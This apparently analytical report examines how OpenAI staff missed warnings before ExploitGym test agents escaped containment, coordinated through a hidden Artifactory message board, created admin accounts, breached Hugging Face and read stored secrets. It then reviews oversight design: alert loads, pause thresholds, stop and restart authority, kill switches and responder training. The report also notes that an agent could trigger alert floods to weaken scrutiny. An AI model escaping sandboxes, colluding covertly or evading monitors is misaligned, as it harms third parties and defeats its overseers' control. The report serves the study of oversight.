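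The team saw agents break a rule by accessing the internet, which is stronger evidence of a problem than behaviour that merely looks odd. What the team did next is unknown. It may have told nobody, told a manager who did nothing, or investigated and decided the matter was minor. Each would need a different remedy.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ways to connect. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

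This failure differs from most of those in the earlier experiments because the alert was correct, and staff investigated it and identified much of what was happening. Better detection would not have changed the outcome, because staff misjudged how they needed to respond to what they found.

The responders in June had probably not found everything, though. Agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory on the evening of 26 June (UTC). OpenAI writes that on 5 July responders investigated and "this time" found an unauthorised user, which suggests that they had not found one in June. If so, the responders gave their advice without knowing how much control the agents already had.

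### The outage and the restart

The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' heavy use took Artifactory down. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day and had a rebuilt service running less than five and a half hours later. Over the two days they also removed a shared login from new research work, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

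The software repair was quick and fairly thorough. It also cleared the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. Responders had kept a copy of the old service's storage, so they could probably still have read the messages. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did before the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

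Closing the known hole was a good reason to put the service back online, but restarting the agents also required a judgement about whether they would look for another. The messages would have been some of the best evidence on that. The logs also recorded three failed attempts, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service at 12:56 UTC on 6 July. A manager could have read these as proof that the new barrier held or as a sign that the agents were still trying to get out, and both readings would have been correct. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed the attempts.

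By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

### How OpenAI learned of the breach

OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between the restart and 19 July. Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, and the break-in continued until 13 July. Hugging Face noticed an intruder. It reported the attack to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

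Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's staff contacted it the next day as possible victims of the attack, to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual account activity in Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

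OpenAI says the stop came shortly after staff investigated the alert, but it doesn't say when they started. The alert may have gone unopened for hours, or staff may have opened it at once and needed the time to understand it. A company could fix a long wait by changing how it pages people, while a slow investigation would require better evidence on the responder's screen or a rule to pause activity before investigating.

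Neither company could easily have connected the two incidents on its own. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own incident response. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. This was close to a hidden profile, except that the facts were split between two organisations instead of between members of one team.

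The companies had been in touch three days earlier, but it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the server name by then. If it had, asking which outside addresses appeared in its logs might have revealed the source on 17 July.

Stopping the model that drove most of the attack took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, staff shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic. The 23 July report was therefore incomplete, and its recipients could have discovered this only by comparing it with a full list of what was running.

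### Why the warnings did not stop the evaluations

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was not watching closely enough. Its misalignment monitors did not run on these evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls this monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

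Missing monitors explain the later part of the case well. For the eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access on 8 July, OpenAI reports nothing that would have alerted staff to what was happening. But missing monitors can't explain the earlier decisions, because people had seen the messaging in May and again in June, and by 5 July they knew that Artifactory had an intruder.

Escalation also clearly failed, and OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and passed them on. The best evidence is from June. On-call responders identified the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response still had not heard about it. The May team may have worked in a distant part of the company, but in June the information seems to have been lost within a single line of responsibility.

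Better escalation would have helped only if the leaders had judged the facts differently from the staff on call. Those staff knew about the message board and still thought the run could continue. They may have reported it upwards in a way that sounded routine, or a manager may have agreed with them. The word "advised" in OpenAI's account implies that somebody received the advice, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

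A third possibility is that staff misunderstood what could go wrong. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a port sweep during one has an obvious innocent explanation. Such a sweep resembles the benign triggers that security analysts described.

The message board was much harder to explain that way. In an invented example, 5% of hacking tests get out of control, and port sweeps occur in 90% of those and 50% of the rest. A port sweep then raises the chance that a test is out of control only from 5% to 9%. If agents in separate runs exchange messages in 50% of the tests that get out of control and 1% of the rest, discovering the messages raises the chance from 5% to 72%. A responder could therefore reasonably dismiss the original alert and still be wrong to dismiss what the investigation found.

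This explanation fits OpenAI's statement that agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't match its usual categories of safety or security incident. It also fits the response on 5 July, which treated the problem mainly as a software flaw that staff could patch. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, makes a related criticism in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He argues that OpenAI had not designed the test environment to hold hostile code, and that engineers have known for decades to assume that an intruder will eventually get out of such an environment.

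However, Horatau is criticising the system's design, and his argument doesn't show what the on-call staff were thinking. A mistaken view of the danger also fits the events of May less well, because the team that saw forbidden internet access could hardly have thought it was planned.

The evidence that unclear authority kept people from acting is weaker. After the breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting one. This suggests the old rules were vague, but a company might make the same promise after any incident. The staff on call in June considered stopping the run and advised against it. Responders took Artifactory offline on 5 July and began stopping evaluations on 19 July, so somebody had the authority to do both.

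OpenAI had also paused another project for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes how the company suspended access to a model after it failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI could therefore interrupt work because of a model's behaviour, at least when the people using the model noticed the problem. Authority over such decisions may still have been unclear on 7 July, since OpenAI doesn't say who decided to restart the evaluations or whether anyone could have objected.

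The advice of 27 June is probably best explained by a misjudgment of the danger, the restart on 7 July by poor escalation, and the lack of alerts afterwards by missing monitors. The written record of the June alert could change this assessment. If the responder closed the alert with a note such as "expected in a hacking test", the first explanation would be right. If the responder instead wrote that the person running the evaluation had refused to stop, unclear authority would become a much more important explanation.

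Outsiders haven't examined how OpenAI staff handled the warning signs. METR's (2026) investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. Nothing published so far indicates that staff were tired, rushed or overwhelmed by alerts, so there is no basis for blaming the breach on these factors.

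### Whether an earlier stop would have prevented the breach

OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying post on the same day, and the post is more critical of the early response. According to the report, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In the post, OpenAI wrote "should" instead, which means that staff ought to have responded earlier, not just that it was possible.

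Hindsight is a problem here, as it was with Challenger, because OpenAI has published the signals that led to the breach but not the other strange behaviour that staff saw that summer. But staff had reason to act in June even without knowing about Hugging Face. They had already established that agents were communicating across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and stopping one evaluation would presumably have caused little disruption compared with a security incident.

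Stopping that evaluation on 27 June might not have been enough, because it would not have changed what the model had already learned. The model that drove the breach had been in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose during one of its training runs. This may be why agents rebuilt the board so soon after the restart, using a different method.

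It would have been more useful if it had led someone to ask where the agents learned the habit. The May team had a better chance to prevent the problem because training was not finished, but it also had less evidence to justify interrupting it.

### The September escape and the replay

OpenAI's plans after the breach address these failures fairly directly. The company is writing rules that require staff to escalate certain kinds of behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary, both of which staff saw before the breach. In the most severe cases, responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a framework under which any employee can also flag misalignment for investigation. In one of the first six cases OpenAI published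 under this framework, models used a software repository as a message board.

The September 2026 escape was the first publicly known test of the new arrangements on a similar problem. Business Today reports that monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Pistillo and colleagues say the review took 2.5 hours, so OpenAI stopped the training run less than three hours after the escape. In July, agents had internet access for more than eleven days before responders began stopping the evaluations.

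That is a large improvement, and it shows that both the people and the software worked quickly at least once. But it is one case, and the times come from OpenAI, which can report response times only for escapes it knows about. Its staff also had an unusually good reason to take the alert seriously, because it came two months after a public disaster that began in much the same way. It is harder to know how they would respond after a year of false alarms.

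OpenAI has also replayed the recorded activity from July through its newer monitors. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying this would have given responders time to interrupt the activity. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

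The 30-hour figure also depends on which escape OpenAI measured from. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, so an alert half an hour later would have given the company far more than 30 hours' warning. OpenAI is therefore probably measuring from a later escape on 9 July, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its test environment and then reached the internet through Artifactory. If so, agents had already had some internet access for more than a day by then, and the published result doesn't show whether the new monitors would have caught that earlier access.

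While investigating the breach, OpenAI also used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it. Monitors adjusted in this way should do well on recordings of the same breach. The September escape is better evidence of how well they work because OpenAI did not know about it in advance.

A replay can't show what the people would have done. Its result depends on responders in July acting on an alert similar to the one in June. On 27 June, responders received a genuine alert, traced it to the right evaluation and discovered the message board, but the run continued for another week. OpenAI could test how responders act by mixing the replayed alert into an ordinary day's alerts, giving them to responders who don't recognise the case, and recording how many stop the run.

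## Team design: workload, roles and rules for stopping

After the July breach, OpenAI introduced a rule for when responders should pause an agent. How well people can follow such a rule depends partly on how many other alerts they have to answer. Industrial plants have worked with limits on the number of alerts for decades.

### How many alerts one person can handle

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (Britain's Health and Safety Executive, 1997) reports that a valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it couldn't leave.

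In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the priorities hardly helped the operators decide what to look at. Other causes were that the screens gave no overview of the process and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The accident influenced EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems that a British-based association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. It gives these benchmarks for one operator when the plant is running steadily:

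| Average alarm rate | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes. With more than 100, operators will probably abandon the alarm system.

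ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, has similar limits. About 150 alarms a day is very likely to be acceptable for one operating position, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should have more than 10 alarms, which allows one or two such periods a day. The standard also recommends giving about 5% of alarms the highest priority. These figures are based more on industrial experience than on experiments showing where people start to fail.

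The 1,009 alerts a day in the running example would arrive at a rate of one every 86 seconds, far above these limits. The 28 that remain after a second filter would arrive every 51 minutes. That rate would be comfortable for plant alarms, which an operator can often deal with in a minute or two, but an alert about an AI agent may mean reading a long transcript. At 30 minutes each, 28 alerts take 14 hours, so one reviewer on duty at all hours would be busy 58% of the time. The unfiltered 1,009 would keep 21 reviewers busy around the clock.

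An oversight team should set its workload limit in minutes of work rather than number of alerts. It should also leave some time free, because delays grow steeply as reviewers approach their capacity.

ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response. By that definition, many security alerts aren't alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine's cybersecurity display on which some alerts are side effects of how the system was installed and never go away. Others need repairs that the crew can't make at sea. Both kinds appear alongside signs of an intruder in the same list. Removing alerts that nobody can act on reduces the load without making anyone work faster, provided somebody still reviews the removed types now and then.

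Conklin and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them (about 3,000). Vectra AI sells threat-detection software, so it has an interest in high figures, but they suggest that many security teams have no effective limit on their alert workload.

### Sending work to people according to their load

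A limit based on average workload doesn't help someone who is unusually busy. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting what reaches a person as their load changes. On the submarine they describe, the technician who watches the cybersecurity display also runs the combat system. Software would estimate the technician's load from data the vessel already records. More than 15 nearby vessels on the tracking system, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load.

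The software would separately estimate how exposed the vessel is to attack, mainly from whether its outside communications are active. It would show the technician fewer low-value alerts when workload is high, and more when exposure is high. It could then handle an alert alone and log it, show the technician the riskiest step, or ask for a full review. When the vessel has a connection, the software could also send the case to specialists on shore.

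Nobody has tested this design. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such data predicts how well people review alerts, and they call this a hypothesis "rather than a result". The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives it some support, since students missed more conflicts when they were busier than usual. But the experiment doesn't show that withholding alerts from busy people makes the whole system safer, because the software may handle those alerts badly.

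The design is also open to attack, because its estimate of load includes the number of alerts, which Conklin and colleagues warn an attacker could influence. An AI agent that set off a burst of harmless alerts, even by accident, could then reduce the scrutiny of its next action. As safeguards, Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every alert the software handles for later audit and regularly sending people a sample to review.

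A safer option for an oversight team with several reviewers is to send each alert to the least busy person qualified to judge it. This moves work between people without removing any alert from human review. But the least busy reviewer may know nothing about the agent or its task.

### Alerts that state their own likelihood

Most alerts are binary, so a barely suspicious transcript triggers the same alert as an alarming one. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each showing how likely a real problem is.

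Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared binary alarms with likelihood alarms while participants also worked on another task. Only some participants could check alerts against the underlying data. People with likelihood alarms trusted the system more, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. Being able to check alerts improved participants' responses to them under both systems, but checking made participants worse at the other task only with binary alarms.

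The running example shows why alert levels help. Of the monitor's 1,009 daily alerts, the 292 with the highest scores include 8 real problems, or 1 in 36, while the other 717 include only one. With two levels, a reviewer can start with the group in which a real problem is about 20 times as likely, instead of having to choose at random among identical alerts.

The levels are useful only if they are accurate, and they would not have been for the long transcripts that Yang and colleagues tested. A team can check them by recording how often alerts at each level prove real. It also needs to check a sample of the lowest-level alerts, since reviewers will reasonably learn to leave those until last.

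### How much an alert should spell out

Wording matters most when several alerts arrive close together. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, published in November 2026, Das, Demberg and Feit asked 114 people recruited online to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on each of these with help from a voice assistant. Before each scene, participants received a briefing that covered either most or only a few of the problems to come.

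The assistant announced every problem to one group in full and in order ("drone 3, battery low") until it ran out of speaking time. For the other group, it took the briefing into account, so it could say just "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with drone 3. It used the time saved to warn about something else.

| | Full alerts in order | Alerts adapted to the briefing |
|---|---|---|
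| Problems caught overall | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Caught after a detailed briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Caught after a sparse briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant mentioned | 38.3% | 94.1% |

The gain after a detailed briefing was not statistically significant. People understood the short alerts well, finding a correct problem after 95.3% of them, compared with 97.9% after full alerts. They did worse when a short alert could refer to several problems, catching 73% of the problems when it fitted three.

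The study doesn't show whether shorter alerts are better, because the adaptive assistant changed which problems it mentioned and when, as well as how fully it described them. It probably helped mainly by telling people what they didn't already know. It also had exact information about what each briefing had covered, and all of its alerts were true.

A company rarely knows what its responders know. On 5 July, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response had not heard of the agents' message board, so an alert that mentioned it without explanation would have confused them. An alert can safely leave out what the same responder confirmed a few minutes ago, but it should explain everything else.

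Better alerts also didn't improve people's memory of what had happened. When Das and colleagues asked about each scene afterwards, the two groups were about equally accurate. One participant said that each alert "was forgotten as the next came up". Someone who responded well to an incident may therefore still need written notes to explain it to the next shift.

### When to pause

Suppose that pausing an activity costs C and that a real problem left running costs L. If the chance of a real problem is p, the average cost of continuing is p × L. Pausing is cheaper when

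p > C / L

If L is fifty times C, the team should pause whenever the chance exceeds 2%. When the chance is just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, but pausing still leads to smaller average losses than continuing.

This calculation assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. If the agent has already done half the damage, the threshold doubles to 4%. The calculation also requires a reasonably accurate estimate of p, which is hard to make when nobody has measured how many alerts are real. Finally, C and L must include everyone's costs. Much of the harm from the July breach fell on Hugging Face, and a company that ignored such harm would set its threshold too high.

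Some stops also cause much more disruption than others. Halting one evaluation for an hour may disrupt almost nothing compared with halting the training of every advanced model, so the first might be worthwhile at a 1% probability of harm and the second only at 20%. A team should usually begin with the smallest stop that would prevent the harm, and widen it if later evidence is more worrying.

Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt suits a case where L is much larger than C.

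Whether an investigation leads to the right decision depends on what people accept as conclusive. If responders recognised 70% of the 8 real problems among the 28 filtered alerts, and never mistook a harmless case for a real one, they would find nothing wrong in about 22 cases, of which 2.4 would be real. Each of those cases would still have about an 11% chance of being real, more than five times the 2% threshold, so finding nothing is not enough to rule out a problem. A clean result would bring the risk down to 2% only if the investigation caught about 95% of real problems.

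The rule also lets a real problem continue for 30 minutes. When 8 of 28 alerts are real, a short pause at the start is worthwhile if half an hour of a real problem would do more than about 3.5 times as much harm as the pause. Teams should probably pause first when an agent may be stealing credentials and investigate first when it may only have cheated on a test.

The rule does well when applied to one past event, but its performance on others is less clear. OpenAI's technical report dates the theft of the 956 secrets on 19 July to 14:43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. If that alert had paged people immediately, a pause within 30 minutes would have come more than two hours before the theft.

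The alert of 27 June was accurate, but because scanning machines is normal in a hacking test, a responder could still have called it a false positive and continued the run without breaking the rule. OpenAI could close this loophole by requiring responders to establish that someone had authorised the activity, not just that it had an innocent explanation.

The September escape happened a month after OpenAI published the rule, yet the run continued for the 2.5 hours of review that Pistillo and colleagues report, five times as long as the rule allows. The decision may have taken too long. People may instead have decided in time but been unable to stop the run, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. The alert may also have fallen outside the category that the rule covers. To find out whether its rule works, a company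 has to record both when people decided to stop the activity and when it stopped.

### What frequent pauses do to the rule

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It says the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff had to examine each type of work separately before it could resume. The monitoring that produces the alerts uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

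Unnecessary pauses put pressure on the people who apply the rule. A researcher who has lost five afternoons to false alarms will argue against a sixth pause, and a manager who counts 49 unnecessary pauses in a row may decide that the team is too cautious. The lost time is real, but a 2% threshold should produce runs of false alarms. The rule can become less strict without any change to its wording. Responders can accept weaker evidence as conclusive, or engineers can move a troublesome type of alert to a lower priority that never triggers the rule.

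A team can resist this by agreeing beforehand on how many unnecessary pauses are acceptable. If the actual number is much higher, the team needs a better monitor or a faster way to check its alerts. Making each pause less disruptive also helps. If engineers save a run's state often enough to halve the loss from interrupting it, a 2% threshold for pausing falls to 1%, and the same budget allows twice as many pauses.

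A fixed rule should make stopping easier for the person on call, who can point to the rule instead of defending a personal judgement. This seems likely to matter at night, when the person who would object is senior and the evidence is incomplete, but nobody has tested it with AI oversight teams.

### Who may stop, and who may restart

A rule for pausing works only if the people who have to follow it have the authority and the means to pause. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work in which an overseer needs control and understanding, and must also be in a fit state to do the job and want to do it properly.

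They also ran workshops with four groups of three people, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants asked for a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities, among other things. The workshops do not show whether clearer roles would help overseers find more errors.

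OpenAI has arranged or planned several decision rights since the breach:

| Situation | Who or what may act |
|---|---|
| A severe alert pages responders | The responders may end the experiment |
| A monitor decides that a research job should stop | The monitor can have the job terminated |
| An employee's long-running session triggers a monitor | The monitor pauses it, and the user decides whether it continues |
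| Nobody answers a page | Software will end the evaluation, once OpenAI has built it |
| Stopped work is ready to resume | A planned protocol will establish who approves this |

The means of stopping have also changed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission each time the job needs output. Withdrawing that permission stops the job. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

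If people use their full 30 minutes, the decision takes about 50 times as long as the stop, so further gains must come mostly from faster judgement or from letting monitors act first. Control Room also works only on the model's output, so a program the agent has already started on another machine could presumably keep running until somebody stopped it separately.

Many team members should have the right to stop, because the loss from a mistaken pause is only C. One responder should be able to act without a colleague's agreement. In Driskell and Salas's naval experiment, juniors under stress often gave way to a senior partner, so a rule requiring agreement could block a junior who was right.

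Restarting calls for the opposite approach, since a mistaken restart risks the full loss. If one approver would wrongly pass 20% of unsafe restarts, requiring two independent approvals would reduce this to 4%. The benefit is smaller if both approvers rely on the same summary. When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, a second signature from someone who didn't know about the message board would have added nothing. A team would gain more by writing down, when it stops an activity, what somebody must establish before it can restart.

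OpenAI lets the user decide whether a paused long-running session continues. The user knows what the agent had permission to do, but also wants the work finished and may have given the instruction that caused the problem. Leaving the decision to the user seems reasonable for small matters, such as an agent editing the wrong file, but much less reasonable when an agent has reached a system outside the company.

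The default response to an unanswered alert should depend on how likely the alert is to be real. In the running example, a filtered alert has a 29% chance of being real, far above a 2% threshold, so the system should pause the agent if nobody answers. An unfiltered alert has only a 0.9% chance, which is below the threshold, so stopping work automatically for each one would do more harm than good. An automatic stop should usually be a pause that preserves the agent's state.

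If Control Room itself stops working, the software refuses all requests for model output until it recovers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, and the company also checks for models running outside it. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop both itself and everyone else's work.

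### Handing over an unfinished case

When an investigation outlasts a shift, someone who did not see it begin has to take over. The best evidence on how to manage this comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied junior doctors at nine children's hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted a handoff method called I-PASS. The letters stand for how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions, what might happen and how to respond, and a synthesis in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

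Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

The study had no concurrent control group, so other improvements in the hospitals could explain part of the change. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or the counting less likely. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, observation with feedback and a campaign to change habits, so the results don't show that printing the five headings on a form would be enough.

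An oversight team could easily adapt the headings. The outgoing responder would explain how much harm the agent could do now, which records people have checked and up to what time, and who owns each remaining task. The plan for what might happen is particularly useful when a team has a stopping rule. A rule such as "If it contacts that server again, pause the run" lets the next person act without repeating the investigation. When the incoming responder reads the case back, the outgoing responder can catch errors, such as "we haven't checked the network log" being repeated as "the network log is clean".

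### Checklists for emergencies

In an emergency, people forget steps they know well. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of critical steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them.

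Small differences in the miss rate per step compound over a whole procedure. If a response has ten critical steps and misses are independent, a team that misses 23% of steps will complete all ten only 7% of the time, compared with 54% for a team that misses 6%.

Because each team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. However, the trial measured whether teams carried out the recommended steps, not whether real patients survived. Teams also knew they were in a simulation and had the checklists within reach, while a responder at home at 3 a.m. has to remember that the checklist exists and where to find it.

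A checklist for a suspected escape might include preserving the agent's state, revoking its credentials, looking for other running copies of the same model and listing the outside organisations it has contacted. Searching for other copies would have helped in July, when OpenAI's first shutdown missed a version that was still running. OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test, which would make this search much faster.

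A checklist helps only after somebody has identified the emergency. A responder who relies on the procedure to define the problem, as the weaker nuclear crews did, could mistake an agent's breakout for a software fault, follow every step of the wrong checklist correctly and leave the agent running. One way to limit this is to make pausing the agent the first step of every checklist for severe alerts, so that the agent is paused whichever explanation turns out to be right.

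## Training: what improves judgement and how long it lasts

Responders must recognise what kind of emergency they face before they can choose the right checklist. The easiest way to improve that judgement is to warn people that their monitor makes mistakes, but in experiments many people who were warned still trusted the machine too much. Letting people experience the mistakes works better, although mostly for the kind of mistake they practised with.

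### Practice with automation that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. They also had two small side tasks.

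All the students heard during training that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and an experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid dealt with nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% did not notice that fault before it became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The students who had practised had also checked the system more while no alarm was sounding, with 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

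When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, similar shares of the two groups failed to notice (22% and 18%). The first group seems to have learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training. It is much better for an oversight team to learn this in an exercise than from an escape that its monitor misses.

When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, about 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which, by contrast, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

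An oversight team that practises only with missing alerts may therefore go on accepting wrong summaries. Its training should include every kind of failure it might meet, such as a silent monitor, a misleading summary, an outdated log and a wrong severity score.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested practice with wrong diagnoses on 88 students, using a similar simulation. Half of them saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), an earlier account of the experiment, mentions that all 88 had been told beforehand to always check.

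Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked every necessary reading. The other five had checked them all, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a gas flow as normal when it was much too low. Teaching reviewers to open the network log may therefore not be enough. A trainer could ask them to write down what the log should contain if the agent's explanation is true before they open it. This exercise is untested, but reviewers would find it harder to look at the log without taking it in.

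Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that training cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects experts and teams. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students still made the errors after practice. But the students had used the aid for only hours, and people who have trusted a monitor for years may be harder to change.

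### Training a team to coordinate under stress

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes an experiment from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), the US Navy's research programme after the USS Vincennes disaster. Officers worked in teams of five on networked computers that simulated the room from which a cruiser's crew tracks nearby aircraft and ships. Each team completed a low-stress and a high-stress scenario, received training, and then completed another of each.

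The trainees learned to notice when the team was under stress, help overloaded colleagues and volunteer information. Some teams also learned a method in which the leader regularly summarised the situation aloud, so the other members needed to report only what differed from the summary. Control teams received neither kind of training.

An oversight team could adopt the leader's summary with almost no effort. It gives everyone the same account of the situation, and a responder whose log contradicts that account has a clear reason to speak. If juniors tend to defer under stress, though, a confident but wrong summary could also keep them quiet, so the leader should ask for contradictory evidence after each summary.

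Green analysed the six teams at one of the experiment's two sites and concluded that training improved performance, but found no conclusive effect of stress level. Fellow students helped rate these teams, and knowing which teams had been trained could have influenced their scores, if they did know. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) covers 60 officers, enough for 12 teams. It reports that training helped most under high stress and that members of trained teams anticipated one another's needs more. The larger sample is better evidence, but 12 teams are still too few to settle how much stress matters.

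The Navy also studied debriefs, in which a team discusses what happened in an exercise or incident and what to change. Navy teams usually went through events in order, and members participated little. In guided team self-correction, the leader instead organises the discussion around a model of good teamwork and asks members for examples of when they did or didn't follow it. The model covers how people exchange information, how clearly they communicate, and how they support one another, lead and take initiative.

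*Guided team self-correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) compared the method in its title with the usual debrief. In the first study, of 25 Navy command teams, members who used the guided method developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, of 13 teams, the teams that used it worked together better and achieved better results.

If an oversight team reviewed a missed alert by going through events in order, it might learn only that somebody closed the alert at 14:10. If the leader asked who had information a colleague needed, the team might learn that another responder had read the network log and told nobody.

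The first of the two studies is weaker evidence for an oversight team, because understanding teamwork better may not lead to better decisions. Across many studies, the correlation between a team's shared knowledge and its performance is about 0.38. Even if this correlation arose entirely because knowledge improves performance, training that raised shared knowledge by one standard deviation would raise performance by only about 0.38 standard deviations.

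### What combined studies say about training and debriefs

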